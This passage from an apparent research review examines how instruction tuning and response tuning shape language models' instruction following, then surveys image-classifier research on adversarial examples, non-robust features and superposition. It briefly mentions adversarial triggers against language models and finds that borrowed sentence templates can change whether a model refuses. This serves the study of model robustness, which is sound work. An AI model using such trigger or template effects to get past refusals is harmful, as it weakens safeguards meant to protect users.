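Instruction tuning helped only partly. Given no examples, T0++, a model tuned on many tasks, was 78% accurate both with a proper instruction and with a template that asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%. But T0++ was the only model whose scores differed significantly between proper instructions and every other kind.

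The answer words mattered more than the instructions. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of one small model was 22.2 percentage points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" meant that it followed. A misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as the answers often worked much better than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly without a proper instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people, like models, still judge whether the sentence follows when the instruction is irrelevant. The bonito result is therefore not good evidence that models fail to understand instructions. The results with misleading instructions are better evidence, because people followed those instructions and most models did not.

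Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during instruction tuning. They used 756 training tasks and 119 unseen test tasks, each with a written definition. They cut each definition down to its list of possible answers, or deleted it entirely if the task was open-ended. A 770-million-parameter model trained and tested with these reduced definitions scored almost the same on the unseen tasks as one trained and tested with the full definitions.

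Kung and Peng compared the model with random guessing to see where the gains came from. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, tuning on a single example per task raised the share of replies in the permitted format from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from about 13% to 43%. Picking one of the permitted answers at random scored 42.6%, so learning the format could account for nearly the whole improvement at that stage. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which guessing cannot explain.

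A simpler explanation for why the definitions hardly mattered is that each prompt also contained two worked examples, from which the model could infer the task. The definitions may have been redundant, in which case the model did not need to understand them or ignore them. Kung and Peng also trained models on examples with wrong answers in the right format, which did little harm when there were 50 or fewer training examples per task. But scores fell when they put wrong examples into the prompts at test time, so the models did use the relation between question and answer in the prompts' examples, even if tuning had not taught them that relation.

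Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. They did not train it further. When they removed the definitions, its score on open-ended tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. So Alpaca did use the definitions, at least where a list of labels could not replace them. Kung and Peng note that some understanding of instructions may already exist after pretraining, a possibility their experiments did not examine.

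### Training on answers alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, looked for that earlier understanding by removing the instructions altogether. For an instruction x and a good response y, the two kinds of training minimize the average of:

- instruction tuning: −log p(y | x)
- response tuning: −log p(y | empty string)

Response tuning teaches a model only p(y), the probability of a response regardless of the instruction. A model trained on a tiramisu recipe learns that such recipes are good responses, but not that the recipe answered a request for one.

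The researchers tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the 1,030 responses in LIMA without the instructions. LIMA is the small dataset whose creators proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. The tuned models then answered ordinary instructions, and another language model compared their answers with those of a model tuned on both the instructions and the responses. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of the time and response-tuned OLMo won 43.7%, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

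Answers often repeat part of the question, so the responses alone could have shown the model how instructions relate to answers. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the responses began by rephrasing the instruction. When they removed most of this rephrasing and retrained OLMo, its win rate was still 43.3%.

Researchers suspected that the base models could already match answers to instructions but gave all answers a very low probability. To test this, they paired instructions and checked how often a model gave the right response to one a higher probability than the response to the other. Base Llama did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

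An example with invented numbers shows how training on answers alone could then be enough. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model gives a probability of 0.1 to another recipe request, 0.001 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.00001 to a poem about autumn. Of these three, it will nearly always write another request. Now suppose response tuning makes anything that looks like an answer 10,000 times more likely, whatever the instruction was. The three values become 0.1, 10 and 0.1, which rescale to about 1%, 98% and 1%. The base model already favoured the recipe over the poem by 100 to 1, and the training kept that ratio while making the recipe more likely than another request.

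However, the ranking test is fairly easy. Two random instructions usually concern different subjects, so a model can often choose the right response by matching topics. It does not have to distinguish a request for a tiramisu recipe from one for the history of tiramisu. The written answers are stronger evidence because a judge compared them with those of a properly tuned model.

Hewitt and colleagues then found that models can learn to follow instructions without seeing suitable answers. They trained Llama models on one narrow task each and tested them on general instructions. A model trained on 571 poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and one trained on school mathematics won 23.7%. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry-tuned model answered in ordinary prose. The mathematics-tuned model wrote in the style of its training data when an instruction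 resembled a mathematics problem. For most other instructions, the main trace of that training was a row of hash marks and a number at the end of the answer. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

Finally, the researchers left Llama's weights unchanged and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of a small hand-written program with three rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer got longer, changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and penalized repetition. None of the rules depended on what the user had asked. The win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, and dropping any one rule cut it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The answers were coherent but often poor. The researchers printed three without picking the best ones, and considered only one, an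 explanation of kickball, really good.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently tested response tuning on four newer base models with three sets of responses. Human raters judged most of the answers acceptable, with an average of 84% for the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, and 90% for a version with 9 billion.

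Models trained on instruction-response pairs still met more of an instruction's requirements than models trained on responses alone. An and colleagues tested this with instructions that each contained several separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone, and Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%. One instruction asked for physics questions, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. The model trained on pairs did exactly this. The model trained on responses alone wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

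An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals. This helps explain why a small share of refusals in the training data can have such a large effect, since the base model seems able to match refusals to the requests that call for them. However, the refusals included the safety policy behind them, so they gave the models some information about what to refuse.

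### Format, or a link learned earlier

These results have two common interpretations. The first is that tuning teaches the model only the format of an answer, so its apparent obedience is superficial. The second is that the model learned during pretraining which answers belong to which instructions, and tuning gets it to use that knowledge.

The two are compatible as accounts of tuning but differ on what the finished model can do. Results from response tuning favour the view that the link between request and reply comes from pretraining. A model that had learned only the shape of an answer might guess a label correctly, as in the experiments by Kung and Peng, but it would not produce an itinerary for Paris when asked for one. The model must be connecting the request to the reply, and it cannot have learned to do so from response tuning.

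Pretraining gives a model many chances to learn this connection. An and colleagues point to question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange. Some developers also deliberately add instruction data to pretraining, which would make the results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally added any such data, and its results were similar to Llama's.

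A connection between instructions and answers that the model learned in pretraining can still be shallow. The model might match topics and common types of request without representing what a particular user wants, which would be consistent with the missed requirements in the physics example. Response tuning shows when the model learned the connection, but not how much of an instruction's meaning the connection uses.

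### Training on unreadable instructions

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* includes a training experiment that seems to favour the opposite conclusion. The researchers used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions in the LIMA dataset, then searched for an unreadable version of each one. The original instructions were too long for this search. They trained three base models on the unreadable instructions, leaving the answers in plain English, and trained comparison models on the shortened instructions in plain English.

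When trained on unreadable instructions, Llama-3-8B won 49.78% of comparisons, Gemma-2-9B won 47.13% and Llama-3-70B won 52.22%. On this measure, the unreadable instructions worked about as well as the readable ones. But response tuning, which uses no instructions, had already achieved 43% in a similar comparison, so a win rate near 50% does not show that the models learned much from the unreadable text.

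The controls are more informative. In these, the researchers trained models with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions. The table gives average scores on a set of standard questions, split into multiple-choice (MC) and free-form (FF) questions.

| Instructions in training | Llama 8B, MC | Llama 8B, FF | Gemma 9B, MC | Gemma 9B, FF | Llama 70B, MC | Llama 70B, FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
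| Natural | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.809 |
| Unreadable | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.707 | 0.799 |
| Empty | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.582 | 0.592 | 0.611 | 0.662 |
| Random tokens | 0.563 | 0.445 | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.635 | 0.631 |

On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model did slightly better after training with random tokens or no instructions than after training with proper instructions. The type of instruction also made little difference to Gemma, except that its free-form score was low after training with random tokens. The largest model, however, scored much higher on both multiple-choice and free-form questions after training with unreadable instructions than with random tokens or no instructions. The models evidently learned something from the unreadable instructions that they could not learn from random tokens.

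The most likely source is the English that remained in the garbled instructions, as in the problem about starfish. A model can still learn from such data which answer goes with which request. Because these instructions kept their meaning, the experiment does not show that instruction tuning works without it. Training on the empty and random instructions, which had lost their meaning, gave worse results in most of the comparisons that involved free-form answers or the largest model.

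Replacing the instructions with random tokens often did more harm than leaving them empty, most clearly on Gemma's free-form answers. One possible reason is that random tokens train the model to treat the user's message as unrelated to the answer, while empty messages do not train it to ignore the connection it learned in pretraining.

Models can also learn to read garbled text. The researchers trained four models on unreadable arithmetic problems and tested them on new ones. The models averaged 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the same problems in plain English, 14.5% with the problems left blank and 11.9% with random tokens. A model trained without the questions is at a clear disadvantage when the answer depends on particular numbers in the question.

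### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Researchers can test what training teaches by removing an instruction's meaning, or by adding a misleading pattern to the training data and seeing whether the model adopts it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If geography questions in the training data usually have this template, a model might learn to treat the template as a sign of geography and rely less on the words.

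The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They gave each kind of fact its own template. Sentences about countries, for example, used the form: a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. They kept the wording this vague so that it would not reveal the subject.

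They then tested five variants of each template, illustrating them with the question about Paris. They also put each pair of names into a template from a different subject, such as the genre template. The last two columns show the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

| Variant | Example | Sensible answer | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | France | 0.94 | 0.40 |
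| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | France | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | none | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | none | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | France | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym variant keeps the sentence pattern but replaces important words with their opposites, so the result is no longer a question about where Paris is. The model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, as often as it did with synonyms. Another clear sign of a problem is that the score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the researchers took the exact wording from another subject's template. The model could give the facts in the usual wording, but often failed to when the sentence pattern was unfamiliar for that subject. Larger models did no better, with a drop of 0.51 for the smallest and 0.54 for the largest.

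The disfluent variant shows that syntax can explain only part of this result. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence of parts of speech as the original, so Shaib and colleagues say that a model relying on syntax should do well on this variant as well as the antonym one. Their model did well only on the antonym variant. Its accuracy on the disfluent variant was 0.13, and the smaller models scored 0.24 or lower. The template helps only when its words also make a fairly normal sentence.

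The antonym result has another possible explanation. Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so a model may represent "located" and its opposite in similar ways. The altered sentence would then resemble the original in vocabulary as well as syntax. Nothing in the training data discouraged this mistake either, since the right answer never depended on the difference between a word and its opposite.

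The vague wording also affects the comparison between subjects. A sentence saying only that Paris is associated with something could reasonably end in "France" or "Europe". In this dataset, the template was the only clue to which kind of fact the sentence was about, so using it was sensible. The experiment shows that a model will learn such a clue when it is reliable, but not that the model would rely on it over clearer information from the words.

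Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behavior in models they had not trained. They tested the models on judging the sentiment of tweets, using templates with words replaced by synonyms. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 on templates they counted as familiar and 0.48 on others. GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick's was 0.33 on both. They call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on these templates. They did not test reasoning models.

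Their method may also exaggerate the drop. They could not check which templates were paired with which examples in training, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with the exact wording. A model will usually do better with templates it has just answered correctly than with ones it has just failed, even after a small change of wording. Some of the gap would therefore appear even in a model that had learned no link between syntax and subject.

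In a further test, they found that templates borrowed from unrelated training tasks could change whether a model refused a request.

The grammatical form of an instruction can also mislead a model about which text it should act on. Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Intention of Instruction*, noticed that a model asked to paraphrase the sentence "Write a creative poem about a turtle" often wrote the poem. They tested models by giving them a text and four instructions and asking which instruction had produced the text. When the three wrong instructions were unrelated to the text, Mistral-7B picked one of the four only 53% of the time. In many of the other cases, it carried out one of the instructions instead.

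GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, picked one of the four at least 95% of the time, and it chose the right one 95% of the time when the alternatives were unrelated. When the alternatives differed only in details, such as the required number of sentences, it picked one of the four 98% of the time but was right only 49% of the time. It identified the kind of response the user wanted but could not reliably match the details. The smaller model had often responded to the wrong instruction altogether, which looks much more like a reaction to the form of a command.

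### Why rewording changes the answer

One wording of a request often works better than another wording of the same request, which shouldn't happen if models responded to the meaning of an instruction. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to ask a version of Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words, and found that accuracy could differ by a factor of four. They then looked inside the network to see whether the less successful prompts had failed to activate the right task.

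Researchers translated the output of individual attention heads into the tokens it made most likely. Some heads produced words that described the task rather than the answer. For a prompt asking for the capital of Japan, one head produced "cities" and "towns". It produced nearly the same words after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which gives examples and never mentions cities. Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of the heads that described the task were the same for written instructions and for examples.

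To test whether the heads had an effect, Yang and colleagues recorded their average activity on one set of prompts and inserted it into prompts that did not specify a task, such as "Japan:" alone. Activity from either style of prompt could make the model perform the task. This restored about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

Prompts that led to wrong answers usually activated the task heads less strongly. Increasing the heads' activity corrected the answers to some of these prompts without any change in wording. In other failures, a different task competed with the intended one. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. The prompt activated heads for naming a product's country and weakened those for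 naming its maker.

This evidence suggests that a model that fails when a request is reworded may still have understood it. A model can represent a task in the same way across several wordings, but too weakly to determine its answer. Something similar may have happened with the instructions in Webson and Pavlick's older experiments, though these did not examine the models' internal activity.

The method favours tasks with short names. Yang and colleagues chose which words counted as describing each task, and a head qualified if one of its ten most likely tokens matched one of those words in at least 10% of prompts. A request for a tactful letter to a landlord has no short name, and the experiments do not show whether models represent it in the same way.

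### From small tuning sets to full post-training

Most of the experiments that altered or removed instructions used about a thousand examples or fairly small models. Companies train their chat models on far more data and then add preference training and reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure how much these later stages add. They ask how long a program must be to make a given model perform a task well:

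C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, with access to the model's weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, the model already held most of the information the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers tried many methods and reported the shortest programs they found.

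Some of these programs were tiny. With one of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 solved 72.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. Without help, none of the three base models in the study solved more than 29.6%. Following precise instructions, such as limits on length, took more information, and the models reached their best scores on that test only with programs of slightly over a megabyte. That is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, but much more than a description of the right format would need.

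Full post-training raised the best score on the instruction test from 49.6% to 70.5% for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. It also made the best performance much easier to reach, so that adding more than about a kilobyte of further information made little difference. The original form of the superficial alignment hypothesis describes this second effect well but is harder to reconcile with the higher scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, however, that the models had trained on data for these tests during post-training, which could partly explain the higher scores.

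The type of training does not show whether a model has learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that very good example answers can teach a model to do things it would not have done on its own. But reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only strengthen behaviour it already had.

The results from small tuning sets are evidence that a base model needs little training to start following instructions. They are much weaker evidence of what a model learns from millions of further examples and comparisons. GPT-4 obeyed misleading instructions more often than the smaller models that Webson and colleagues tested. They suggest that its scale, better data and preference training may all have contributed, but OpenAI had published too few details for them to tell which did.

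Preference training also differs from response tuning in that its training signal depends on how well an answer fits the request. The people who compare two answers see the request and can prefer the answer that fits it better. None of these studies tested whether a model still learns to do what users ask when developers hide the requests during preference training.

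## Image-classifier experiments on robust and non-robust features

The idea that adversarial triggers exploit non-robust features comes from research on image classifiers, where experimenters can test it more directly. An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a category such as "cat". A search can find changes to those values that are too small for a person to notice but make an accurate classifier label a cat as a dog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

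In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers make these errors because they have learned patterns that do predict the right category. Many researchers had treated the errors as flaws caused by overfitting to a limited set of training pictures or by the number of dimensions in an image. The difference matters for language models too, because a trigger that exploits a predictive pattern may be using something that also helps the model answer ordinary questions correctly, while a trigger that exploits a flaw reveals little about how the model answers them.

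### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose there are two categories, cats with the label y = +1 and dogs with the label y = −1, and that each feature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then:

usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

E stands for the average over ordinary images x. The result is positive if the feature tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. For robust usefulness, an adversary first changes each image in the most harmful way allowed:

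robust usefulness = E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)]

Here δ is the adversary's change to the image. In these experiments, it can be any change whose length stays below a limit. A feature is robust if its average stays positive after the adversary's changes. A useful feature whose average turns negative is non-robust, because the adversary can make it indicate the wrong category.

In an example with invented numbers, one feature is ear shape, with +1 for pointed and −1 for floppy, and it matches the label in 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The other feature is a faint texture in the fur, which matches the label in 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8. Redrawing an ear would take a large change to many pixels, but a small change can overwrite the texture.

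| Feature | Usefulness | Largest shift the adversary can cause | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fur texture | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |

Suppose a classifier adds the ear score to three times the texture score and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A typical cat has an ear score of 1 and a texture score of 1, so its total is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. If the adversary lowers the cat's texture score from 1 to −0.5, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier answers "dog" even though the ears are still pointed.

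Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't push a classifier to use ears rather than texture. Adversarial training does. At each step, it searches for the most harmful allowed change to each image and trains the classifier on the changed version, where relying on the texture leads to errors.

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple statistical model to explain how a pattern too faint to see can predict a category so well. Suppose two measurements average (1, 0.1) for cats and (−1, −0.1) for dogs, with variances of 1 and 0.01 within each category. The best classifier weights each measurement by its cat average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The two measurements are equally informative, because the second differs less between categories but also varies less within them. Changing the first measurement by 0.25 moves the classifier's score by 0.25, while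 the same change to the second moves it by 2.5. The average cat scores 2, so lowering its second measurement by 0.25 is enough to make the classifier label it a dog. In this model, robust training acts as if the data varied more than they do, which reduces the weight on the second measurement most.

### Training sets that keep one kind of feature

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers as filters. Most of their reported detail concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They built a training set of robust features as follows:

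1. They trained a classifier with adversarial training, so that it relied mainly on robust features.
2. They showed it a training image, such as a frog, and recorded the activity in its last hidden layer, which holds the features it uses to choose a category.
3. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity.
4. They gave the adjusted image the label "frog".

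They picked the starting image without regard to the frog's category, so whatever remained of it should not help predict the label. They built a second set the same way, but with an ordinary classifier as the filter. Those images still looked mostly like the random starting images, so a person might see a truck labeled "frog".

They then trained new classifiers on each set in the ordinary way and tested them both on unaltered photographs and under attack. The attacks used changes of length 0.25 and 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than 1% of its range.

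| Training | Unaltered test images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that changing only the training data can make a classifier more robust. The last row is stranger because the classifier learned to label ordinary photographs by training on pictures whose labels mostly seemed wrong. New classifiers with a different architecture gave the same results, so the altered pictures did not just encode the first classifier's weights.

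The name "non-robust set" is slightly misleading, though. An ordinary classifier can use ears as well as texture, so filtering images through one does not remove every robust feature.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They chose a wrong category for each training image, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary classifier put the image in that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still plainly looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "frog". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

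With the wrong categories chosen at random, the new classifier labelled 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a larger collection of photographs, sorted into nine groups of animals, it scored 87.9%. It had never seen a normal frog with the label "frog". Only the adversarial change systematically connected its training pictures to their labels, so that change must have contained something that also occurs in real frogs.

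In a stricter version, each category had one fixed replacement label, such as "frog" for every picture of a dog. The visible content of a picture therefore always predicted the same wrong label, and a classifier that learned from it would call ordinary dogs frogs and score about 0%. The new classifiers scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animals.

The stricter version addresses an objection that Gabriel Goh raised in a discussion in the journal *Distill*. Goh pointed out that a small adversarial change can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label. When the labels are random, this shift makes the robust feature weakly predictive, so the classifier could learn from it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that this leakage was possible in *Discussion and Author Responses*. But with fixed replacements, the robust features strongly indicate the original category,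 and a slight shift cannot reverse that. The classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues trained also followed the non-robust patterns more often than the visible content.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. A feature could combine a robust, useful part, such as ear shape, with a fragile part that predicts nothing. It would count as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness came from the ears. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this as a weakness of the definitions but not of the experiment. An attack on such a feature would change only the fragile part, so a classifier trained on the relabelled pictures would associate the ears with the wrong category and fail on ordinary photographs.

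Eric Wallace, who had also led the work on universal triggers for text, offered another explanation. The labels in these experiments come from a trained classifier, and its mistakes contain information about what it has learned. A fairly accurate classifier might label a horse in a green field a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A second classifier trained on that mistake would learn the same association and classify many real frogs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, because the second classifier could succeed only if the first had relied on patterns that hold in real photographs.

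That reply seems right, but it also shows how little the experiment reveals about which patterns these are. People can easily see and understand a green background, so it is a poor reason to call something a frog but not an unintelligible one. The experiment also shows that non-robust patterns are sufficient for fairly good accuracy, but it does not measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on them when the ears are also visible.

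### Errors that belong to a single network

In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that seem to be mere bugs. The images fooled one classifier, but other classifiers trained in the same way still labeled them correctly. New classifiers trained on these images did not learn to label ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not remove the problem.

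Nakkiran's result also supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial images transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers learn the same fragile pattern from the data, a change to that pattern should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues had tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the most easily fooled by images made for the original classifier. Nakkiran's pictures fit this trend because they do not transfer and classifiers learn nothing from them.

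Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured the distinction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each classifier under attack, they trained four more copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They took the difference between the copies' average predictions for the original and altered pictures, then divided it by the typical difference between ordinary pictures from the two categories. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had changed category. A score near 0 means the change fooled only the classifier it was made for, and Crawford and colleagues call these pictures adversarial bugs.

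A repeat of the relabelling experiment gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed replacement labels. With images built to be bugs, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance.

The two types also differ in stability. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Normal adversarial images kept their false category 95.1% of the time, while the constructed bugs kept theirs only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct category 85.7% of the time.

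The mix of types depends strongly on how much the adversary may change the image. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The first column gives the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights that still work well when changed slightly.

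| Largest change per colour value | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks mostly exploit bugs, and somewhat larger ones almost always exploit patterns that the copies share. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but did not make the shared patterns harder to manipulate. The average length of change needed to manipulate them was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. If bugs and shared patterns are separate weaknesses, that would explain why sharpness-aware training reduced one without affecting the other.

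The measurement assumes that a pattern belongs to the data if other copies respond to it, but copies with the same architecture and training could share a quirk that is not in the data. This is less of a worry because the failure to learn from bugs ties the score to performance on real photographs. Crawford and colleagues also describe the two types as ends of a continuous range.

These two types match two of the readings of adversarial triggers. A trigger resembles a bug if it works only because of one network's weights, or a non-robust feature if it exploits a pattern many models have learned.

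### Features tied to one kind of training

A pattern can be predictive and shared yet have little to do with what is in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the usefulness of non-robust features only in supervised learning, where a classifier trains on labelled images. If these features capture something real about frogs, they should also help a network that learns about images in another way.

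Li and colleagues tried three other training methods, none of which uses labels during the main stage. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. Li and colleagues trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets, then added a simple classifier to each and measured its accuracy. To compare methods fairly, they divided this accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images.

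On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the natural accuracy with all four learning methods. Non-robust features worked well in supervised learning but kept only 30.7% with the worst of the other three methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training, much like a meaningless mark planted in every picture of one category.

Features extracted from the three other kinds of network also transferred poorly, which suggests that using a supervised classifier as the filter for the non-robust set had not made the comparison unfair. Adversarial images transferred poorly between training methods too. They usually fooled supervised classifiers with other architectures but rarely fooled a network trained by another method, even one with the same architecture.

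This narrows what "useful" means without refuting the relabelling experiment, since nobody disputes that the patterns predict labels. A feature that only helps predict labels is weaker evidence of knowledge about frogs than one that also helps fill in a missing patch of a frog image. A similar question arises for language models, because they go through several kinds of training in turn, and a pattern that raises the score in one may be useless in another.

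Li and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on the robust set kept little of their apparent robustness under a stronger attack, with an accuracy of 12.37% in one supervised comparison. They inferred that robust features in the data are not enough to produce a robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues saw the same drop but explain it differently. At the two attack sizes where the gap was widest, only 30.9% and 9.6% of successful attacks were bugs, whereas most should have been if robust training data simply left classifiers exposed to bugs. The classifiers seem to have learned fragile patterns from pictures that were supposed to contain only robust ones, probably because robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. On this view, a dataset alone cannot determine which features a network will use, because that also depends on how the network processes the pictures.

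### Interference between stored features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to the data, while another explanation attributes it to how a network stores what it has learned. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues used small networks to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A network can do this if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. In one example, a network had two dimensions for five features. When every feature was usually present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

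Superposition costs accuracy because the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the case of three features in two dimensions, with directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network stores a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃. It reads out the third feature by taking the dot product of this sum with w₃:

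readout of feature 3 = a₃ − 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂

If only feature 3 is present, at strength 1, the readouts of the three features are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The network sets negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 0, 0 and 1. Adding 0.4 each of features 1 and 2 lowers the readout of feature 3 from 1 to 0.6, although feature 3 has not changed. If all three features have a strength of 1, their directions cancel and the network stores (0, 0), the same as for an empty input.

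In a larger network, the overlaps are smaller but there are many more of them. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an adversary raises each of them by 0.02. Each one adds only 0.002 to the target's readout, but together they add 0.8. Ordinary inputs almost never contain this combination, so training does little to make the network robust to it. A person looking at the change would see noise, because the 400 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

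Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in the 2022 toy networks, under attacks that could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment with networks that had 20 dimensions for 100 features. They varied how often the features were present, which controls how many of them a network stores. With the original type of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Testing the reverse direction, they found that adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. Vulnerability also depended on how the networks arranged their features, and dipped when the features were in opposite pairs. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of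 superposition would predict.

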